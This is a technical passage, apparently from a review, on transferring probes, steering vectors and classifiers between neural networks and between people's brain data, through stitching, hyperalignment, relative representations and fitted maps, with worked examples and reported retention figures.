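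The new test also ranked other senders in a sensible order. Agreement fell least when the sender was a copy of the receiver, more when it was trained from a different seed, and still more when it was trained by self-supervision. So even networks that differ only in their seed ignore somewhat different things.

In a second experiment, neither network had been trained on the coloured pixels. The sender had been trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When the photographs used for stitching contained the pixels, ordinary stitching layers learned to use them, whichever target they were trained on. The synthetic images greatly reduced this effect and often removed it.

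Robust networks are trained to resist small image alterations designed to cause mistakes. Earlier stitching experiments had found them functionally similar to ordinary networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same similarity using ordinary stitching on unaltered images, but found clear differences with the synthetic images. Two robust networks agreed with each other more than two ordinary networks or a mixed pair did. This suggests that robust training leads networks to ignore the same things, and that a readout might transfer more reliably between them, although the experiments did not test readouts for separate concepts.

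The new test may be too strict for some purposes. The synthetic images start as noise and need not resemble photographs, so two networks could disagree about them and still support the same readout on every photograph anyone would use. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of true similarity to check their results against, and they studied only image classifiers. One version of the method also failed with a larger vision transformer, where it could not find the trivial map between a network and itself.

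### Swapping activity in both directions

A stitching layer replaces the receiver's whole activation vector, so it only has to produce one workable vector for each answer. It can also use parts of the sender's activity that do not affect the sender's own behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* introduces a causal test that restricts both possibilities by replacing only part of the activation vector and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as it should.

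The method learns an orthogonal map for each network, Q_A and Q_B, up to a scale factor. These rotate the two networks' activations into a common space, where the first few coordinates are meant to hold everything that matters for behaviour. Let D be the matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero. For activation vectors a and b of equal length, the altered vector for network B is

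b′ = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B b + DQ_A a].

Suppose both networks must count the symbols in a sequence and then produce one response per symbol. Network A has counted five symbols and network B has counted two. If the selected coordinates hold the count, B should produce five responses after receiving A's values for them. Training and testing cover swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between different inputs within each network. The reported score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

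The test worked well between recurrent networks, which update one activation vector as they read a sequence, when the networks differed only in their random seed. Scores were low between recurrent networks and transformers, although their activations were fairly similar by two standard measures of representational geometry. This makes sense because the transformers recount the symbols at every step, so changing a stored count has little effect on them. For the recurrent networks, an ordinary stitching map was almost perfectly accurate with only two dimensions, but a swap needed about four coordinates, so two dimensions were not enough to capture how the networks represent the count.

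The coordinates this method selects can still include some activity that doesn't affect behaviour, and most of the experiments used small networks and simple counting tasks. The method also requires writing activity into both systems, which is rarely possible in a brain. *Model Alignment Search* describes a variant for a system that researchers can only record from. It trains the altered vector to resemble a recorded vector with the right count. In simulations, this variant outperformed ordinary stitching when researchers tested swaps into the read-only network, but confirming such a result in a real brain would require stimulating it.

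Larger models can also have similar activations without a measurable causal effect when states are transferred between them. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examined three pairs of language models that generate text one token at a time. In all three pairs, the activations could be aligned, and matching one model's states to the other's worked well above chance. But transferring states during text generation had a measurable effect in only one pair. The pair that included Mistral-7B showed no measurable effect, even though it had some of the best matching scores. A readout only has to score activations, so it might still work across models where transferring states during generation fails.

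### Fitting the map on other data

A map fitted with the labels of the final test can learn the classification itself, because it can send any separable groups to the regions the readout assigns to each class. A fair test is to fit the map without those labels, freeze it, and then apply the readout to new inputs. Fitting the map on a different kind of data is also better, because with the coloured pixels, even direct matching relied on a cue present in both the fitting and the test images.

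Hyperalignment mostly meets this standard because it pairs people's responses by the moment in the film, without using the categories that a later classifier has to distinguish. Requiring the maps to be orthogonal would not be enough on its own. If two category centres are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a reflection swaps them exactly, so Procrustes alignment fitted on shifted labels could match evenly spaced categories to the wrong ones, just as a stitching layer can. This is much harder with a film, because one orthogonal map has to fit the responses to thousands of moments, which lie at many different distances from one another.

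However, testing on another part of the same film can miss some mistakes. Faces and speech often occur together in films, so if a region responded to faces in one person and to speech in another, hyperalignment could align the two responses. New scenes from the film might not reveal this mistake, but silent pictures of faces would.

Several studies have tested their maps on separate experiments. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* used maps fitted on about an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to align responses from a different experiment. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* fitted maps on an hour of film viewing by 80 people, then measured how well their brain activity overlapped during seven unrelated tasks, including gambling and language. *Hyperalignment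 of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation* tested between-subject classification on a separate dataset in which people imagined moving an arm.

The clearest exceptions are maps fitted on the same categories that the classifier must later distinguish. In the 2011 study that introduced hyperalignment, classifiers identified animal species more accurately with maps fitted on responses to animal pictures than with maps fitted on responses to the film. Pairing people's responses to the pictures requires knowing which species each picture showed. Some of the advantage could therefore come from using the test categories to fit the maps, so the film-based result is a safer estimate of how well a readout transfers.

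## How do relative representations avoid fitting a map?

Hyperalignment, the shared response model and stitching layers all estimate a matrix that turns one system's activation vectors into another's. Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations to avoid this step. They choose a fixed list of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar its activation vector is to each anchor's. Rotating a network's space changes the vectors but not these similarities.

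### The method

1. Choose K anchors, such as 300 training images, and keep them in a fixed order.
2. Run the anchors through the first network and record their activation vectors a₁ to a_K.
3. For any other input, with activation vector x, compute the cosine of the angle between x and each anchor's vector. The K cosines, in order, are the input's relative representation.
4. Train a classifier, or the decoder of an autoencoder, on these relative representations.
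5. Run the same anchors through a second network, compute the relative representations of new inputs there, and feed them to the trained classifier or decoder.

The relative representation always has K entries, so the two networks can have layers of different widths. Step 5 involves no labels or training, so Moschella and colleagues call it zero-shot stitching. However, the classifier has to learn from relative representations, which a probe already trained on raw activations can't use directly.

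### Rotations, stretches and shifts

Suppose the anchors have the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input has (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so its cosines with the anchors are 3/5 and 4/5, and its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8).

A second network has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees. Its anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input is at (−4, 3), but the relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying every activation by ten would not change the relative representation either.

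Stretching only the first axis does change the relative representation. If a third network doubles the first unit, the input becomes (6, 4), the anchors become (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the relative representation becomes about (0.83, 0.55). A classifier trained on the first network would then receive different numbers for the same input. The method therefore fails to the extent that networks differ by more than a rotation and an overall change of scale.

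Shifting the origin also changes the cosines, because they measure angles from zero. Adding 2 to the first unit for every input moves the input to (5, 4) and the anchors to (3, 0) and (2, 1), which gives cosines of about (0.78, 0.98). If the shift is much larger than the differences between inputs, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction and every cosine is close to 1. Moschella and colleagues argue that the normalization layers in many networks keep activations roughly centred. Subtracting each unit's average is safer than relying on those layers.

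### How the readout moves

A readout on relative representations is a weighted sum of cosines, with one weight vⱼ for each anchor. Write âⱼ for an anchor's activation vector scaled to length one. Then

Σⱼ vⱼ cos(x, aⱼ) = (x · Σⱼ vⱼâⱼ) / ‖x‖.

Apart from the division by the input's length, this is an ordinary readout on the raw activations, with weights Σⱼ vⱼâⱼ. In the example, suppose the readout gives the first anchor a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. The equivalent raw weights are (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1) in the first network and (0, 1) − (−1, 0) = (1, 1) in the rotated one. The latter are the weights we got in the first section by rotating the cat readout 90 degrees.

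The readout transfers between networks as a set of coefficients for combining anchors, and each network supplies its own anchor vectors. The number of anchors matters because the readout's weights in a network's original space are always a combination of these vectors, so the readout can't use any direction that the anchors don't span.

### The first experiments

Moschella and colleagues first tested the method on two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, which assign every word a fixed vector. They used 300 randomly chosen words as anchors for about 20,000 others. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 for the raw embeddings and 0.86 for the relative representations. With relative representations, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word, but its ten nearest neighbours in the two sets overlapped by only 34 to 39 percent.

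They then trained autoencoders from five seeds on each of four image collections and connected the encoder from one training run to the decoder from another. The average reconstruction error was about 100 with raw activations and 8 with relative representations, which was still higher than the 3 measured when encoder and decoder came from the same run. On CIFAR-100, the most varied collection, the error with relative representations rose from 3.5 within a run to 18 across runs, and depended heavily on the pair of seeds.

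A harder test used different networks for different languages. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative English product reviews, using relative representations from an English language model. They then applied it to reviews in other languages, using a separate model for each language. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. The retention figures assume that guessing scores 50.

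| Reviews | English classifier, raw activations | English classifier, relative representations | Classifier trained on that language's raw activations | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 91.6 | 79% |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 88.2 | 75% |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 47% |

The same classifier scored 90.1 on English reviews. Comparing the Japanese result with this figure would exaggerate the loss, because even a classifier trained on the Japanese model scores lower.

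Results on ImageNet's 1,000 classes were weaker. Moschella and colleagues used three vision transformers and a convolutional network called RexNet. A classifier trained on relative representations from one of the transformers scored 79 with that transformer and between 31 and 48 with the other three networks. Across all four classifiers, the scores with another network ranged from 31 to 62, which is 42 to 79 percent of the score of a classifier trained directly on that other network's raw activations. The test was demanding because some of these networks differ in architecture or training data as well as in seed. Classifiers trained on raw activations could be applied to another network only when the widths matched, and in those pairs they scored below 0.1.

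Performance drops more when the distinctions are finer. On CIFAR-100 photographs grouped into 20 broad categories, the same transformer's classifier retained 88 to 93 percent of its performance with the other networks. With the 100 original classes as labels, it retained 77 to 88 percent. A readout for a subtle concept may therefore lose more than the results for broad categories suggest.

Relative representations can also lose information that raw activations would have carried over. XLM-R is a single language model trained on many languages, so its activations for different languages are already compatible. A classifier trained to predict star ratings from Japanese reviews scored 59.5 on English ones when it used XLM-R's raw activations, but 39.5 when it used relative representations.

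### Choosing the anchors

When the networks are frozen, accuracy rises steadily with the number of anchors. Moschella and colleagues suspect that using too few anchors caused part of the ImageNet losses. These were largest for the classifier trained on RexNet, which has more units in the layer they used (1,280) than there were anchors. When a network trains together with its relative representations, adding anchors doesn't always help, and training sometimes collapses.

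Anchors also need to be varied, since repeating one adds no information. For word embeddings, random anchors worked about as well as anchors chosen to lie far apart or near the centres of clusters. Using only very common words as anchors made matching somewhat worse. The choice of anchors mattered more for pictures. In a comparison of two vision transformers, using anchors that were far apart raised the mean reciprocal rank from about 0.28 to 0.38. This measure is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The cosine similarity between the two networks' relative representations of a picture was 0.96 or higher in both cases, so a high similarity alone is weak evidence that the method can tell pictures apart.

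The anchors can be different inputs as long as they have the same meaning, and they can come from outside the task. When Moschella and colleagues used parallel sentences from Wikipedia as anchors instead of translated reviews, the score fell from 82.8 to 78.5 for Spanish and from 78.5 to 70.4 for French, but hardly changed for Japanese. An extension described by Maiorca uses 1.6 million pictures and their captions as anchors to connect an image network to a text network.

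Collecting such pairs can take work. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by trial and error, Maiorca and colleagues got matching pictures from two versions of a game by replaying the same actions with the same random seed. The activation vectors for the anchors also kept changing as the network learned. To slow this change, they used a running average of each anchor's vector, with a weight of 0.999 on the old average at every step. Another method starts from a small set of known pairs and searches for more. It achieved comparable results with about a tenth as many known pairs.

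### Translating back into raw activations

Inverse relative projection makes it possible to keep a classifier trained on raw activations. It computes an input's relative representation in the source network, then looks for the activation vector in the target network that has the same similarities to the target's own anchors.

Write the source network's anchor vectors, centred and scaled to length one, as the rows of A, and the target's as the rows of B. A source vector x of length one has the relative representation xAᵀ. The target vector ŷ should satisfy ŷBᵀ = xAᵀ as closely as possible, and the solution is

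ŷ = xAᵀ(Bᵀ)⁺,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The last step restores the target's average and typical length.

The product Aᵀ(Bᵀ)⁺ is the same for every input, so inverse projection is in effect a linear map computed from the anchors. If the anchors span the space and B = AQ for a rotation Q, this map is exactly Q. If instead B = AW, where W stretches some directions, then ignoring the scaling to length one, the map is the transposed inverse of W, so it shrinks the directions it should stretch.

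Cosines also discard the length of an input's activation vector, and inverse projection can't recover it. In Maiorca's experiments, rescaling every activation vector to a different length barely affected many classifiers. A readout that compares a weighted sum with a fixed threshold is more vulnerable, because halving the vector halves the sum and can move it below the threshold.

The pseudoinverse magnifies small errors if many anchors point in similar directions. Maiorca drops anchors that are too similar to ones already chosen, repeats the selection from several starting points, and averages the reconstructions. In a question classification test, a few well-separated anchors worked better than a larger, more redundant set.

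Across seven image and text datasets, classifiers lost 3 to 20 percentage points of accuracy when Maiorca connected them to another network in this way. Accuracy fell from 95 to 92 percent on CIFAR-10, but from 82 to 62 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The translations looked better when measured by cosine similarity. Vectors translated from Spanish, French or Japanese models into an English one had a similarity of 0.97 with the correct English vectors, but different English sentences in that model already had an average similarity of 0.93.

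### Fitting a map on the same anchors

If the anchors already determine a map, one could use them to fit the best rotation. Maiorca compared this method with relative representations, using the same anchors for both, about as many as the layers had units. The table shows scores with linear classifiers, averaged across pairs of networks.

| Task | Original network | Relative representations | Fitted rotation | Fitted affine map |
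|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 80% | 93% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 76% | 30% | 71% | 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 50% | 91% | 94% |
| Types of question | 87% | 36% | 79% | 82% |
| Topics of encyclopedia entries | 78% | 16% | 66% | 66% |

The fitted maps did much better on every task. Before fitting them, Maiorca standardized each unit's activity, which removes shifts and some stretching. But the rotation still reached 68 percent on CIFAR-100 when every vector was scaled to length one instead. Part of the gap may arise because a fitted rotation combines evidence from all the anchors and gives the classifier raw activations, whereas in a relative representation, an error in the similarity to each anchor becomes an error in one of the classifier's inputs. With random anchors and cosine similarity, avoiding the fit is convenient but much less accurate.

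### Learned anchors and whitening

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, changed both the anchors and the measure of similarity. Their anchors are weighted averages of the activation vectors for several thousand shared inputs. If the rows of Xᵢ are network i's activation vectors for these inputs, its anchors are

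Aᵢ = PXᵢ,

where each row of P contains nonnegative weights that add up to one. P is the same for every network, so each anchor is the same mixture of inputs everywhere. Training adjusts P so that the anchors cover the data, point in different directions and have similar lengths. If several networks are available for training, it also makes their relative representations of the same input agree. Averaging many inputs has the further advantage that it reduces the errors peculiar to each one.

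Their similarity measure replaces the cosine with

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ),

where x and a are column vectors, μ is the network's average activation vector, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the units vary and how they vary together. Subtracting μ removes any shift. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ has the same effect as first rescaling the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening.

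In the example, suppose the first network's activations average zero and Σ is the identity matrix. The input (3, 4) then has similarities 3 and 4 to the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Doubling the first axis changes the input to (6, 4) and the anchors to (2, 0) and (0, 1), and raises the first unit's variance to 4. The similarities are still 6 × 2/4 = 3 and 4 × 1/1 = 4.

The same holds for every invertible affine map. If each vector x becomes Wx + c, then x − μ becomes W(x − μ) and Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, so the new similarity is

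(x − μ)ᵀWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹W(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ).

Like canonical correlation analysis, whitening gives tiny fluctuations as much weight as the main signal. Svendsen and colleagues reduce this effect by mixing Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix, so the invariance is no longer exact.

Tests of the method used the same four kinds of image network as Moschella and colleagues, with 300 anchors and the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. P was trained without the network being tested. A classifier from one network, applied to another, retained 96 to 99 percent of the performance of a classifier trained directly on the second network's raw activations, compared with 63 to 89 percent when using random anchors and cosine similarity. For sentiment classification in five languages, scores were within about 3.5 points of those of a directly trained classifier.

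The improvement was even larger for four small language models. Svendsen and colleagues measured how often a sentence's relative representation in one model was closest to the same sentence's representation in another. This happened for 0.3 to 10 percent of sentences with random anchors and cosine similarity, and for 82 to 96 percent with the new method. The sentences came from templates, so the test covers a narrow range of language.

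Neither change was enough by itself. Learned anchors with cosine similarity did about as well as random anchors, and whitening with random anchors often did worse than the original method. Svendsen and colleagues suggest that random anchors often lie close to the average, where noise has a large effect. They compared whitening only with ordinary cosine similarity, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would come from subtracting the average alone.

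The new method is also less simple than the original. Performance levelled off at about 5,000 to 10,000 shared inputs, or 5 to 15 for each unit. Every new network has to process all of them, and also needs enough data to estimate its covariance matrix. With that many paired activation vectors, one could fit a rotation or a linear map directly, but Svendsen and colleagues did not make this comparison. The image results therefore show that the method can transfer a classifier almost without loss, but they don't show whether it does so better than a fitted map. They also don't guarantee that the method will work if two networks differ by a strongly nonlinear map.

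### Kinship with representational geometry and hyperalignment

The table that records a network's representational geometry has one row for each input. An input's relative representation is the part of its row in the anchors' columns. If every input were an anchor, the relative representations would make up the whole table. Researchers who compare geometries usually reduce two such tables to a single score, whereas Moschella and colleagues use the rows as coordinates for the inputs.

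Relative representations therefore transfer perfectly if the relevant part of the table is identical in both networks, and any differences become errors in the classifier's input. Maiorca cites later work arguing that separately trained networks place the same inputs close together but differ in their global geometry. If so, similarities to distant anchors are less reliable than similarities to nearby ones.

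Relative representations also form a common space, as in hyperalignment. Converting a network's representations into this space requires only that network's own anchor vectors. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguishes translation through a universal representation like this one from direct translation between two networks. Maiorca's thesis makes the same distinction and treats both methods as uses of a known correspondence between inputs. Maiorca has no theory for predicting whether two networks are similar enough for either method to work, so each pair has to be tested.

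Hyperalignment needs the same kind of correspondence, with the moments of a film in place of anchors. But it fits one map to thousands of moments, so noise in a single scan has little influence. With relative representations, a noisy recording of an anchor affects the same coordinate of every representation that uses it, which is a serious problem for brain data.

For this reason, Maiorca's study of eight people who looked at photographs in a scanner first trained a small network for each person and hemisphere to predict a picture's label from brain activity. It then computed relative representations from these networks' activations instead of raw voxels, with 300 pictures as anchors. Matching the same picture between people worked substantially better than with the networks' raw activations or their principal components, but the mean reciprocal rank was still only 0.07 to 0.19. Because the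 networks had learned to predict the labels, some of this agreement may reflect only the category of each picture. The approach also still requires fitting networks to each person, although it fits no map between people.

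## How much of a readout survives translation between artificial networks?

Most existing readouts use raw activations rather than relative representations, so reusing them on another network usually requires a fitted map. Several groups have measured how well this works in language models. In these models, a direction in activation space can serve as a probe or as a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse requests.

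### Measuring retention

The formula for retention compares the translated readout with one trained directly on the target:

retention = (translated score − chance) / (target's own score − chance).

Suppose chance is 0.50, the target's own probe scores 0.90, and the translated probe scores 0.84. Measured above chance, retention is 0.34/0.40, or 85 percent. Dividing 0.84 by 0.90 would give 93 percent, but the same calculation would give 56 percent for a probe that guesses at random. For a steering vector, the score is the change in behaviour it causes, and the baseline is the model without steering.

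The ratio becomes erratic if the target's own readout barely beats chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. The ratio also depends on how performance is measured. Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so good probes get similar values even when one separates the classes much better than another. Suppose the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and its scores follow a bell curve in each class. A translated probe that separates the classes only two-thirds as well, measured in standard deviations, still has an AUROC of about 0.90 and a retention of about 84 percent.

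### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

Write h_A and h_B for the activation vectors that networks A and B produce for the same input, and suppose a forward map gives h_B ≈ Mh_A + b. Adding a steering vector δ to h_A moves the mapped vector by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (Mh_A + b) = Mδ.

A steering vector therefore goes through the forward map, without the constant.

A probe has to give B's activation vectors the scores it would have given A's, which requires the reverse map, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

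w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The translated probe therefore has weights Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts every score equally, so it leaves their ranking unchanged but can change which scores pass a fixed threshold.

Suppose network B doubles network A's first axis. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). In network A, the original probe gives an input at (3, 4) a score of 7. In network B, the same input is at (6, 4), and the translated probe gives 0.5 × 6 + 4 = 7. Translating the probe as if it were a steering direction would have given it weights of (2, 1) and a score of 16.

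If M has an inverse, N is that inverse, and the probe rule is the transposed inverse from the first section. A map between networks of different widths has no such inverse, so researchers fit the reverse map separately. If M is a rotation, N equals Mᵀ, so Nᵀw equals Mw and the two rules give the same result.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested translation between nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different seeds. The readouts came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder has one readout per feature. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and from the third layer on it reconstructed their activations worse than always predicting their average would. After a single Procrustes rotation,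 it explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

The individual features recovered much less. McCann compared how strongly each feature responded to the same text in two copies. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. Even after rotation, only 15 to 51 percent of the features had a correlation above 0.5. Reconstruction is an easier test. In a smaller network McCann studied, sparse autoencoders scored 94 to 98 percent on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation can therefore line up the main directions of variation and still leave many readouts unreliable.

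A steering vector added to another network without translation can disrupt that network's predictions as well as fail to steer it. McCann added vectors from one copy of Pythia-70m to the other copies without rotating them, and they changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's.

*Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) used 1,000 shared anchors to translate between two image autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Rotations, linear maps and affine maps all gave satisfactory results, but comparing them suggested that the two spaces differed by more than a rotation.

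### Later versions of the same network

Further training usually starts from a network's existing weights, so a later version may keep much of the original's coordinate system. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that separated toxic prompts from harmless ones that sounded alarming. It took the probes from four base language models and applied them to two successors of each, one trained to follow instructions and the other to imitate another model. Without a map between the models, the probes' scores on held-out prompts changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

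This doesn't hold for every update. TESSERA is a network that turns satellite observations into vectors. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) trained a classifier on version 2's vectors to distinguish four types of land cover, then froze it. Its accuracy was 93.7 percent on version 2's vectors but 6.1 percent on those of version 1.1. After a small network translated the older vectors, accuracy rose to 91.7 percent. If guessing scores 25 percent, the classifier kept 97 percent of its above-chance accuracy.

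### Different sizes within one model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger language models of the same family. They trained the forward and reverse maps together on web text, so that each map reproduced the target model's activations and the two maps were nearly inverses. They then used the maps to stitch the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other, and measured the stitched model's next-token prediction loss.

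| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Stitching a smaller model into a larger one raised the loss 11 to 39 percent above the larger model's own, and stitching a larger model into a smaller one raised it 8 to 17 percent above the smaller model's own. With GPT-2, the small-to-large stitch had almost the same loss as the smaller model alone, so the smaller model's limits could explain most of the increase. With Gemma, the stitched model was much worse than either model alone, so the map between them must have lost something too.

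Probes transferred better than one might expect from these losses. Chen and colleagues moved probes from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one, using eight datasets with yes-or-no labels. On average, an ordinary linear probe from the smaller model was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few features of a sparse autoencoder also worked on most datasets without retraining, but they did poorly on the datasets about code and language. Retraining these probes on the same features restored their accuracy, so the translated features still contained the information, but the old weights no longer suited them.

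Chen and colleagues also moved steering vectors that make Gemma-2 answer English prompts in another language. The table shows the percentage of responses in the intended language for six of the 20 languages they tested. Without steering, this percentage was at most 1 percent.

| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
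| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

German transferred almost perfectly, whereas Latvian failed completely. For French, the 9B model's own vector worked so badly that the translated one had a retention of more than 700 percent. Retention is therefore meaningful only if the target's own readout works.

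Languages that were more common in a sample of web text generally transferred better. Chen and colleagues had fitted the maps on the same collection of web text, so the fitting data contained little Latvian or Hungarian. The smaller model's own vectors produced Latvian half the time and Hungarian 72 percent of the time, so a lack of these languages in that model doesn't explain the failures. In another experiment, vectors for following instructions, such as formatting rules, transferred less well than vectors for most of the common languages. Chen and colleagues took the instruction vectors from chat prompts, and they suspect that the maps failed on the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat, which were not in the fitting data.

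Researchers can also fit a map without running any text through the models. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used the vectors with which a language model's last layer scores each possible next token. Within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the similarities between these vectors follow much the same pattern in models of different sizes. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map on the vectors for 100,000 tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors for behaviours such as refusal and flattery between models. These steering vectors act in the middle layers, so the method depends on those layers using directions similar to the output layer's.

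Each token vector is a readout, because its dot product with the activation vector gives the token's score. Under the rules above, a map fitted on readouts works for steering vectors only to the extent that the two models differ by a rotation and an overall change of scale. The transfer between Llama models worked anyway, which suggests that the relevant directions nearly satisfy this condition.

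### Between model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering, the two uses of a direction, across three language models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted affine maps from each model to each of the others, using 12,800 Wikipedia passages chosen without regard to any concept. They then transferred probes and steering vectors for two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews.

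Even within a single model, the best probe is usually not the best steering vector. The simplest direction for a concept is the mean difference, which is the average activation for examples with the concept minus the average for those without it. A probe works better if it gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. For truthfulness in Gemma, the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the best probe, yet adding the mean difference to the activations made Gemma favour true answers. Sadeghi and Becker therefore transferred directions adjusted in this way as probes and mean differences as steering vectors. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount.

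Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave twelve cases. The translated probes retained 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's AUROC above chance. The steering vectors retained 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own vector, and in 11 of the 12 cases they retained less than the probe did.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call retention of 80 percent or more strong and retention below 50 percent weak. By these criteria, two cases were strong for both uses, one was strong for probing but weak for steering, and the other nine were inconclusive. When they measured the separation between classes instead of AUROC, the probes retained only 65 to 79 percent and beat the steering vectors in nine cases rather than 11. The cases also share three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many cases. For a third concept, whether the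 model can answer a question, probes also retained more than steering vectors (89 to 96 percent, compared with 30 to 79 percent). For now, the difference between probing and steering looks like a tendency of these three models.

Using the wrong rule had a much clearer effect. In the four cases with Gemma as the target, probes retained 86 to 91 percent under the probe rule but −10 to 17 percent under the steering rule. Steering vectors taken from Gemma retained 62 to 81 percent under the steering rule and almost nothing under the probe rule. A rotation, for which the two rules give the same result, carried probes about as well as the affine map in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, both for sentiment with Gemma as the target, it retained 57 and 76 percent, compared with 86 and 91 percent for the affine map.

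A translated steering vector can work without resembling the target network's own vector. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had 72 and 70 percent of its effect. Gemma's own vector, a mean difference, lies mostly along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so judging the transfer by cosine similarity would have wrongly suggested that it had failed.

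The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in activations for new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent for the texts about the two concepts. Some of the loss in steering may therefore come from the text used to fit the maps.

### How the fitting text changes retention

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this by changing the text used to fit the maps. They fitted linear maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models, which came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They moved three readouts between models: a steering vector for refusal, a direction that scores how likely an answer is to be correct, and a probe for sentiment. They left out target models whose own refusal vector or correctness direction did not work.

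The table shows average retention. For correctness, the baseline is the model's accuracy without the direction, so a negative value means that the translated direction lowered accuracy. The sentiment values use average accuracies and a baseline of 50 percent.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, science questions | Correctness, common misconceptions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
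| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 19% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 80% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 98% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the task itself | 102% | 88% | 98% | 100% |

The same readouts can transfer between the same models almost perfectly or not at all, depending on the text used to fit the map. Random directions retained at most 1 percent of the refusal effect, so the transferred vector does not work merely by disturbing the model.

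A few prompts from the right region were enough for refusal. When Armstrong and colleagues added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions, average retention rose from 54 to 102 percent. Retention was at least 80 percent in 97 percent of the 500 runs, though the worst run reached only 44 percent. The correctness direction improved more gradually as they added prompts from up to 200 questions per dataset.

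The prompts used to fit the map must also have the right form. The ordinary questions included 600 from the science collection used to test correctness, but retention for correctness there was only 16 percent. The correctness direction scores a question followed by a possible answer, and the map was fitted only on questions.

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a coverage score, which measures how much of a readout lies in directions that vary in the fitting data. Let each row of X be one of the source network's activation vectors for the fitting text, with the average subtracted. They fitted the maps by ridge regression with penalty λ. For a readout δ defined as a mean difference, the coverage score is

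c = ‖Sδ‖/‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

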